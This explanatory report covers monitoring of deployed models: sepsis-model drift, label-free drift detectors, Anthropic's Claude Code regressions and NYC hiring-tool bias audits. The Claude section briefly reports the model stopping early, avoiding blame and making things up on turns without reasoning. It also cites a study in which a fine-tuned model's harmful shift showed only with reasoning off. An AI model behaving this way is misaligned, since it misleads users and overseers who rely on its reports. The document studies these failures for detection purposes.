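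Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, with version 1 running silently on the same patients. Version 2 had a higher AUROC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a threshold that suits one hospital may be badly wrong for another.

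*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues that a low AUROC after deployment can be a sign of successful treatment, and suggests interpreting version 1's 2021 Michigan result that way. This may be part of the explanation, but version 1 still did poorly at some sites when nobody could see its scores. That comparison is imperfect, because doctors at those sites were acting on version 2's alerts.

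Two studies tested version 2 in silent mode, which avoids the problem of treatment. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, followed 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area. They calculated the AUROC for each week of the study, which lasted almost six months, and found no drift. The AUROC varied more with the definition of sepsis used as ground truth, and was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 under three established definitions. A hospital that changed its definition while monitoring the model could mistake the resulting change in AUROC for drift.

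The other silent study comes from Tufts Medicine, also near Boston. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay is counted once, and 0.62 when predictions are assessed hour by hour. There were six false alerts for every true one when counted by stay, and 24 when counted by prediction. The count by stay uses only the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, so it discards earlier false alerts for the same patient. Tufts used the model without local retraining, which may have lowered both results.

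These are the figures counted by stay or encounter, with Sepsis-3 as the definition for version 2:

| Setting | Version | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Medicine, 2018–19 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–25 | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2, silent | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts Medicine, 2024 | 2, silent | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

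The 2021 study used a different definition of sepsis, so its row is not strictly comparable with the rest. Version 2 is clearly the better model, but most of the patients it flags still don't have sepsis. At the four health systems, staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours.

### Input alarms compared with measured accuracy

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of monitoring on the same patients. The study used a model that checks chest X-rays for 14 conditions and 239,235 X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 arrived at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. One monitor tracked the model's AUROC. The other reduced each image to a short list of numbers, combined these with the model's outputs and tested whether recent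 X-rays differed from earlier ones.

The input monitor detected the first wave of COVID-19 after some delay, but the model's AUROC, averaged over 14 conditions, barely changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that accuracy monitoring can miss real drift. A hospital could also read the result as a false alarm, since the model was ranking patients about as well as before, though an average can hide a problem with one condition. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, and the scores for single conditions were more likely to show a change. An input alarm is therefore a good reason to re-test a model but a weak reason to switch it off.

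Sample size limited this method as well. When the researchers raised the share of male patients, the test never gave a clear signal with 500 images, but it detected a 40% increase with 4,000. A small provider may need months to take that many chest X-rays.

In other hospital data, input alarms did coincide with worse predictions. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. When one hospital changed how often it ordered two common blood tests, their monitor detected the shift, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. An upgrade to a third blood test, for heart damage, caused no detectable shift. The monitor found no shift when it treated the pandemic period as a single block, but it found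 one in April 2020 when it used a rolling 14-day window.

### Looking for harmful drift without labels

Newer methods try to raise an alarm only when a change in the inputs makes predictions worse. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, D3M, which measures disagreement between models. D3M trains a model whose last layer can generate many slightly different versions, all consistent with the training data. For many random batches of familiar patients, it records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main model. These rates give the normal range. In use, D3M raises an alarm when the rate for a batch of new patients is higher than nearly all of them. The idea is that the versions disagree more on patients for whom the training data didn't settle the answer, where the main model's predictions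 are less reliable.

The researchers tested D3M on a model that uses hospital records to predict death within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on later patients. Its accuracy hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms, while other methods raised more. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older patients, accuracy fell, and D3M and the other methods all detected the problem. D3M was less reliable on small batches. On a heart disease dataset with 50 patients per batch, it detected the decline 69% of the time on average, with results that varied widely between runs, while a simpler test detected it 98% of the time.

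A monitor can also use the model's own confidence to estimate its accuracy before any outcomes arrive. For example, if a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should fall ill. The estimate depends on the probabilities being reliable, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* notes that they become unreliable under severe drift. The method also wouldn't work directly on the Epic model, because a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. *FMMO* (2026) proposes combining confidence estimates with tests for input drift, since one may catch what the other misses.

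Two papers from autumn 2026 give further reason not to rely on input drift alone. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes common drift metrics as only weakly correlated with actual loss of performance, and instead tests how the shifts seen in live data would affect the model. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tested monitors on radio signals, not patient data. An input-drift detector flagged 43% of the windows in one harmless condition but only 13% in one where the model's errors had become severe. A monitor that estimated the model's error directly, averaged over five windows, caught 96% of degraded cases and raised false alarms in 8% of harmless ones.

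Methods that use only a patient's inputs and the model's response cannot detect pure concept drift. If the same kinds of patients arrive and the model has not changed, D3M's versions disagree as often as before and the model is just as confident, even if the relationship between fever and sepsis has changed. To detect that change, a hospital has to review the charts of some recent patients, including patients the model did not flag.

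## Falling quality in a deployed language model: Claude in 2025 and 2026

A language model can get worse even when its users ask the same questions and its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Other software picks a server, adds standing instructions, sets how long the model reasons and turns its calculations into words. An update to any of this software can make the answers worse. This is neither data drift nor concept drift, because the inputs and the right answers have not changed. Epic's sepsis model, by contrast, ran into trouble when the hospital's patients changed.

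Developers guard against this with *regression tests*, in which they run a fixed set of tasks before and after an update and compare the scores. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested its updates in 2025 and 2026, but each time users noticed a decline before the tests detected it. The company later published an account of what had gone wrong.

### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, first describes a routing fault. On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their follow-up messages tended to go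 there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain Thai characters, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The problem lasted until 28 August for two Opus models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

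The hardest fault to trace was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Claude chooses each word from a list of probable ones, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most probable. The compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug, but engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

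Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. When writing code, a model may make a syntax error, correct it after the code fails and still pass the task, so the score stays the same while the user waits longer. Anthropic also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change.

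### Three product changes in 2026

The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), covers changes to Claude Code and two related products. Quality did not fall for developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API), which is good evidence that the models' weights did not cause the decline.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. In this case the tests did show slightly lower intelligence, but also much shorter waits, and Anthropic thought the trade was worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.

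On 26 March Anthropic made a caching change that was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a fault, the software deleted it on every later turn as well, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The fault went undetected in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

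Anthropic called these long-idle sessions a corner case, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) estimated in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. He had 11 of them open when he wrote. A test suite that always starts a fresh session would never trigger the fault.

On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It did not publish the number of tasks or say whether 3% meant percentage points. With enough evaluations,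 at least one is likely to show a drop by chance, though a similar drop in two models makes that explanation less likely.

Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be true of the model weights, even though the company knowingly accepted slightly weaker answers when it lowered the reasoning effort. The distinction probably won't reassure Claude Code customers much, since they pay for the whole product.

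### How many tasks it takes to see a three-point fall

Suppose Claude solves 70% of programming tasks before an update and 67% after it. A tester might want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% *power*), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If each version gets its own random set of tasks, the number needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

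where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here, 7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.2211) ÷ 0.0009 gives about 3,760 tasks per version, or 7,520 in all. With 500 per version, the size of the widely used programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the tester would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the fall.

Running the same tasks on both versions is much cheaper, because neither version can get a better score by drawing easier tasks. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply a test from 1947 that looks only at the tasks on which the two versions disagree. Here is an invented result for 1,000 tasks:

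| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 635 | 65 | 700 |
| Old version fails | 35 | 265 | 300 |
| Total | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

The result changed on 100 tasks. If the update had made no difference, about half of these should have gone from pass to fail, but 65 did. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. A tester who ignored the pairing and treated 70% and 67% as scores from separate sets of tasks would calculate that a gap at least that large occurs by chance about 15% of the time, and would probably dismiss it.

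For paired tasks, the flip rate replaces the bracket in the formula. Kübler and colleagues give 10% as a typical flip rate between a model and an optimised version of it, and at that rate about 870 tasks are enough. More tasks are needed if the versions disagree more often. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that pairing usually cuts the variance by about half, which would put the requirement near 1,830 tasks.

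Some flips happen only because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers per task reduces this noise. In one of Wang's examples, two models trained from the same starting point attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A paired comparison put them 1.7 standard errors apart, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five successive stages of training raised the gap to 3.5. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), written at Anthropic before either incident, recommends both pairing and repeated answers and gives a general sample-size formula.

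Even a good average score is the wrong way to detect a fault that affects few requests. Suppose the routing fault halved Claude's success rate on the 0.8% of requests it first affected. The overall rate would fall from 70% to 69.7%, and a tester using a separate set of tasks for each version would need about 420,000 tasks per set to detect the drop. During the peak hour, when the fault affected 16% of requests, about 1,100 per set would be enough, provided they all ran within that hour. A record of which server handled each request could have exposed the fault without anyone scoring an answer.

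Running more tasks doesn't help if the test conditions differ between runs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that changing the computing resources given to the test machines moved scores on a programming benchmark by six percentage points. That is twice the fall in the example, and repeating the test on the same unequal machines would only give a more precise estimate of a difference that includes the machines' effect.

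One safeguard is to compare a model with itself first to find out how much apparent change is only noise, as Kaplan (2026) does in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan's experiments on safety behaviour in two small models also give a reason to test at the reasoning setting that customers use. After one model was trained on harmful medical advice, its answers looked almost normal when it reasoned first, but shifted clearly when Kaplan switched its reasoning off.

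A test that finds no regression may have been too small to detect one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The tester decides beforehand how large a change would matter, and calls two versions equivalent only if the confidence interval excludes any larger change. Under that rule, weeks of tests with no detected loss would not have been enough to clear the April prompt unless they were precise enough to rule out a loss of three points.

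### The 6,852 session files

While Anthropic was investigating, outsiders were studying their own logs. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 Claude Code session files from 30 January to 1 April, containing 234,760 tool calls. Claude itself wrote the analysis, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo.

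The clearest finding is that the way Claude worked changed. It read 6.6 files for each edit up to 12 February, but only 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%, and interruptions by the user rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls. None of these counts requires ground truth, and together they are decent evidence that Claude was behaving differently on this user's projects.

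They are much weaker evidence of the cause, because the work had changed too. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, across more projects. Logged requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. The early baseline is also small, at roughly 1,200 edits compared with about 15,000 in the March period, and most of the January logs were gone. A script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid blame fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user wrote the script in response to such incidents, so earlier ones may have gone uncounted.

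The analysis attributed the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display, so stored transcripts would lack reasoning that had taken place. The analysis had partly allowed for this by estimating the length of hidden reasoning from another log field, which correlated closely with length where both were visible. By that estimate, reasoning length had already fallen by about two-thirds in late February. Cherny pointed to a different change, made on 9 February, that let the model decide how long to reason.

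The dates only weakly support InfoQ's conclusion that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes. Much of the fall in reading came before the effort change of 4 March. The March period used for the main comparison ended before the caching fault began, and the files stop two weeks before the length prompt was introduced. The February change fits the timing better, but Anthropic did not list it among the causes. Somebody would have had to run the same tasks under each setting to separate these explanations.

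### User reports and private logs

User complaints are a slow and noisy way to detect faults. In both years, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the early reports from ordinary complaints. The routing fault lasted 30 days before the first fix, and the caching fault 15. Each fault also affected different users at different times, so the reports seemed to contradict one another.

Some complaints also don't come from a single fault. After similar reports about Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, found several small problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, but no large problem that would explain a steady decline. When Claude runs inside an automated process, there may be nobody watching to complain about failures. One user quoted by InfoQ said such failures go unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream".

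Outside measurements can be just as hard to interpret. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports one security company's claim that code quality fell by 47%, but gives no method that would let a reader check it. Another company found that Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks, only one percentage point more than the older Opus 4.1. In January 2026 users discussed a public benchmark that ran 50 programming tasks on Claude Code once a day. Even if the tasks stayed the same and only 10% of results changed between pass and fail, chance could move the score by about nine points between two days. However, Thariq of the Claude Code team confirmed a fault that had lasted from 26 to 28 January, so users' reports of a problem that month had some basis.

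Outsiders can detect a change in a model more cheaply if they don't try to measure quality. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single word from a model every hour and records the probabilities used to choose it. Over more than four months, the method found 37 suspected changes among 189 services. It can't show whether a change made answers worse, and using it on Claude's API would have missed all three product changes of 2026.

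Anthropic's remedies have a similar gap. In 2025 it promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous ones on its live systems, which should help with server faults. But if those tests call the API, they too would miss a fault in Claude Code. The 2026 remedies address Claude Code more directly. Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the standing prompt. It would also put changes that might lower quality through a trial period, then release them gradually. Anthropic didn't say how small a fall in quality the new evaluations could detect.

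The remaining difficulty is access to the conversations in which Claude failed. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, and acknowledged in 2025 that this slowed the investigation. Dropping the limits would be a poor solution because they protect users' code and personal information. In 2026, bcherny read five sessions that one user had identified and found that Claude had made things up on turns where it had done no reasoning. This was a useful lead, but people submit the sessions that annoyed them, so such a sample can't be used to estimate how common a fault is.

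Anthropic has promised tools for investigating feedback while preserving privacy. Counts such as the number of files read per edit or how often users interrupt could help, because software can calculate them without showing anyone the text. Engineers would still need some users to let them read their sessions, including ones that went well, to learn whether a change in those counts means the work is worse or only different.

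## Bias audits under New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from screening job applicants with an *automated employment decision tool* unless an independent auditor has checked the software for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

### What employers have to do

The law applies to AI and statistical tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that this covers an employer who relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion. An employer who gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight could decide that the law doesn't apply. Employers make this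 decision themselves, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Under DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the employer or employment agency is responsible for the audit, not the vendor that made the tool, though a vendor may commission an audit for its customers to use. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped build or use the tool. But DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, and the company that wants the audit normally pays for it.

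The employer must post the summary, or a link to it, in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios described below, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also publish the date it began using the tool, and notify applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days before using it. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper.

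The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool. Federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply. DCWP sends complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Applicants can also sue, and a case against the software company Workday is testing whether a vendor can be liable.

### How auditors calculate the ratios

When a tool decides who advances to the next stage, the auditor calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants who advance. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

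Under the *four-fifths rule*, which comes from US federal guidelines of 1978, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact on a group. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law has called it "merely a rule of thumb", and Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to meet it.

The rule does not account for sample size. In the example, one fewer successful woman would lower the ratio to 0.78 and the tool would fail, even though a gap as large as 50 against 40 would occur by chance about 16% of the time if the tool treated men and women alike. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 50% and 42%, chance could not plausibly explain the gap, but the ratio would be 0.84 and the tool would satisfy the rule.

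Other tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cutoff. For these, the auditor calculates a *scoring rate*, the share of a group with a score above the median for the whole sample, and divides the scoring rates in the same way. Gerchick and colleagues object that few employers use the median as their cutoff, and the choice of cutoff can greatly affect the ratio. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 550 men and 450 women score above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width and the employer interviews only the top 10%, it will interview about 122 men and 78 women, a ratio of 0.64, but the published ratio will still be 0.82.

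### What researchers found in 116 audits

Gerchick works at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on civil rights, and the team also includes Metaxa, who led the work on chatbots and abortion law. The city keeps no central collection of bias audits, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for them through search engines and on the websites of employers and auditors. Employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the team saved permanent copies. They left out one report that vanished before they could check the data they had taken from it.

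By November 2024, researchers had collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry survey found that over 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software. That software doesn't always include a tool the law covers, so the gap doesn't show how many of them broke the law.

An earlier search by Wright and colleagues (2024), summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, found only 13 audit reports. These contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no audit is breaking the law or has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.

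In the larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because an audit that covers two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups and all their combinations has up to 23 ratios. If each of the 23 had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would have at least one that did. Some low ratios will be due to chance, especially in small groups, so the 53% figure doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate.

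The low ratios appeared only when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not when they compared all men with all women. The researchers sorted the results into sets, such as all the racial comparisons for one tool. Among the sets with a ratio below 0.8, 41% included a non-White group whose rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

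Some auditors seem to have misunderstood the calculation or chosen their own version. Under the law's definition, an impact ratio can't be higher than 1, because the denominator is the rate for the most selected group. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removed Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants from the results.

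### Whose applicants are in the data?

About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but those people had not necessarily applied to the employer that published the audit. DCWP lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they are hiring for different types of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time, so a first-time user can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants.

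Pooling data across employers can hide a serious problem at one of them. Suppose an employer advances 50 of 100 men but only 25 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.50. Other employers using the same tool together advance 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. In the pooled data, 500 of 1,000 men and 475 of 1,000 women advance, and every employer can publish a ratio of 0.95.

Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were reading. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to share some results. Pooling data across employers is legal and could plausibly explain the overlap, but a job applicant who reads JetBlue's audit would probably assume it describes hiring at JetBlue.

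When there is too little real data, the auditor may use *test data* instead. DCWP set no standards for this data beyond asking for an explanation of where it came from. Test data appeared in 16% of reports. In some audits, a random number generator produced the scores for fictional applicants, so the results did not measure bias in the hiring tool. In others, every group had the same selection rate.

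Vendors and auditors nevertheless made confident claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of "any biases", although the audit's public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, marked every result green. One auditor passed tools even when it had no demographic information for most applicants, and the researchers found no audit in which it had failed a tool.

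### When applicants don't give their race or sex

Many applicants leave the demographic questions blank. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of at least some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Auditors count these applicants in the summary but leave them out of the ratios.

To see how much this can matter, suppose 200 of 400 men advance and 180 of 400 women do. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, and the ratio is 0.90. Another 200 applicants, 80 of whom advance, don't give their sex. The true ratio depends on who they are:

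| The 200 unknown applicants | Men who advance | Women who advance | Lower group's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a bias audit | 200 of 400 | 180 of 400 | 0.90 (women) |
| The 80 who advance are men, the other 120 women | 280 of 480 | 180 of 520 | 0.59 (women) |
| The 80 who advance are women, the other 120 men | 200 of 520 | 260 of 480 | 0.71 (men) |
| 100 of each sex, and 40 of each advance | 240 of 500 | 220 of 500 | 0.92 (women) |

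There could therefore be strong bias against women or against men despite the published figure of 0.90. The two extreme cases are unlikely because they require every unknown applicant of one sex to succeed and every one of the other sex to fail. The last row is more realistic if people of both sexes skip the question for similar reasons, but nobody can confirm from the published audit that they do.

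Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits of this kind for the real audits. They took one group at a time, assumed that all *x* unknown applicants belonged to it, and then supposed that either none or all of them had advanced:

selected ÷ (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*).

In the example, the lower limit on the women's rate is 180 ÷ 600, or 30%. Dividing by the men's rate of 50%, which this method holds fixed, gives a ratio of 0.60. In the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones. They doubted that this would hold in practice, but acknowledged that the assumption behind the 70% figure is implausible too. The 70% figure is the share of ratios for which the audits can't rule out a value below 0.8,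 not an estimate of how many tools are biased.

DCWP forbids auditors from filling in missing data by guessing applicants' race or sex from their names and addresses. The ban keeps wrong guesses from distorting the ratios, but it leaves auditors few options other than persuading more applicants to answer.

### Why fairness measures can conflict

Even with complete data, an impact ratio measures only one kind of fairness. An employer might also want qualified applicants from every group to have the same chance of advancing, or want those who advance to be equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they belong to. It often can't achieve all three at once.

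Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 50 from A and 30 from B are qualified. The difference might come from unequal schooling, past discrimination or who happened to apply. Here are three tools the employer might use:

| Tool | Advance from A and B | Impact ratio for B | Share of qualified applicants who advance (A, B) | Share of advancing applicants who are qualified (A, B) |
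|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 50, 30 | 0.60 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Has equal selection rates | 40, 40 | 1.00 | 80%, 100% | 100%, 75% |
| Has equal error rates | 50, 38 | 0.76 | 80%, 80% | 80%, 63% |

The perfect tool violates the four-fifths rule. The second tool has an ideal impact ratio, but it turns away ten qualified people from group A and advances ten unqualified people from group B. The third tool advances 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups, but its precision is lower for group B because fewer of B's applicants are qualified.

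By the same arithmetic, ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS could both be right. The two groups of defendants had different recorded rates of reoffending. A score that meant the same risk in each group was therefore bound to produce different error rates unless it predicted perfectly, so someone had to decide which kind of error mattered more.

New York's audits use selection rates, so auditors don't have to find out which applicants were qualified. But they also can't tell from a low ratio whether a tool is biased or is accurately reflecting differences in qualifications between groups.

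US civil rights law deals with this in a second step, by asking whether a screening test measures what the job requires. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that this question applies to AI as well as it did to older tests. Burrows also warns that the Trump administration is attacking this part of the law. If the administration succeeds, a low impact ratio in a New York audit will carry less legal risk for the employer, at least at the federal level.

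### Swapping the name on a résumé

In a *name-swap test*, the tester copies one résumé under different names, such as names more common among Black or White Americans, and asks a language model to score each copy. Because everything else is identical, a consistent difference in scores must come from the name.

An impact ratio compares different people with different résumés, so it can disagree with a test that changes only the name on a résumé. A tool might mark applicants down for long gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have raised children. Changing "Emily" to "Greg" would not change its scores, but the tool could still have a low impact ratio for women. Another tool might take a few points off for certain names and still have a good ratio because applicants with those names were better qualified on average.

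Name swaps also avoid some of the problems in New York's audits. The tester assigns the names, so no demographic data is missing. The tester can also run the test before any real person applies. But a name can also suggest age or social class, and the result depends on the résumés and instructions the tester chooses.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral for hiring bias. Simple instructions not to discriminate had seemed to remove bias in plainer tests, but they failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company description and a request to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, with the models favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. The models are old now, but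 a model can still pass a simple name-swap test and then fail under the instructions an employer would really use.

These results don't contradict the audits in which non-White groups had lower selection rates, because the tools and questions were different. Gerchick and colleagues mention that future laws could require tests of this type. The tests would complement impact ratios, since an employer that found a low ratio could swap the names to see whether the tool was reacting to them.

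### Enforcement and what changed in 2026

*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) suggests that DCWP never wanted to regulate AI. Mayuga, who then headed DCWP, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, that it had received no new resources for the law, and that there had been few complaints.

According to DLA Piper, a report that December by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective" and gave a good reason why complaints were rare. The Comptroller's staff had made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias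 audits and carried out the HireVue audits mentioned above.

DCWP had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. Nobody has ruled on these, so the true number may be lower, but the gap suggests that DCWP's checks weren't thorough.

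The check was also weak because its 32 companies came from lists that Cornell University and the ACLU had made of employers with published audits. Employers that had ignored the law completely couldn't have been among them.

DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much beyond responding to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer reviews of audits and more use of the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified. Those three steps were probably the most likely to uncover employers that publish nothing.

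Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has been the department's commissioner since early 2026. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to review their compliance. By November, the department had more money and staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but Levine's own strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, published in October.

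There is much less sign of change in how the city applies Local Law 144. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still said that enforcement would tighten if DCWP carried out the recommendations. That month, DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still announced that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023 and listed no new rule. The page explained which violations people can report online, but these instructions may predate the Comptroller's report.

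New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the rules for bias audits. There seem to be no public reports yet of a fine under Local Law 144.

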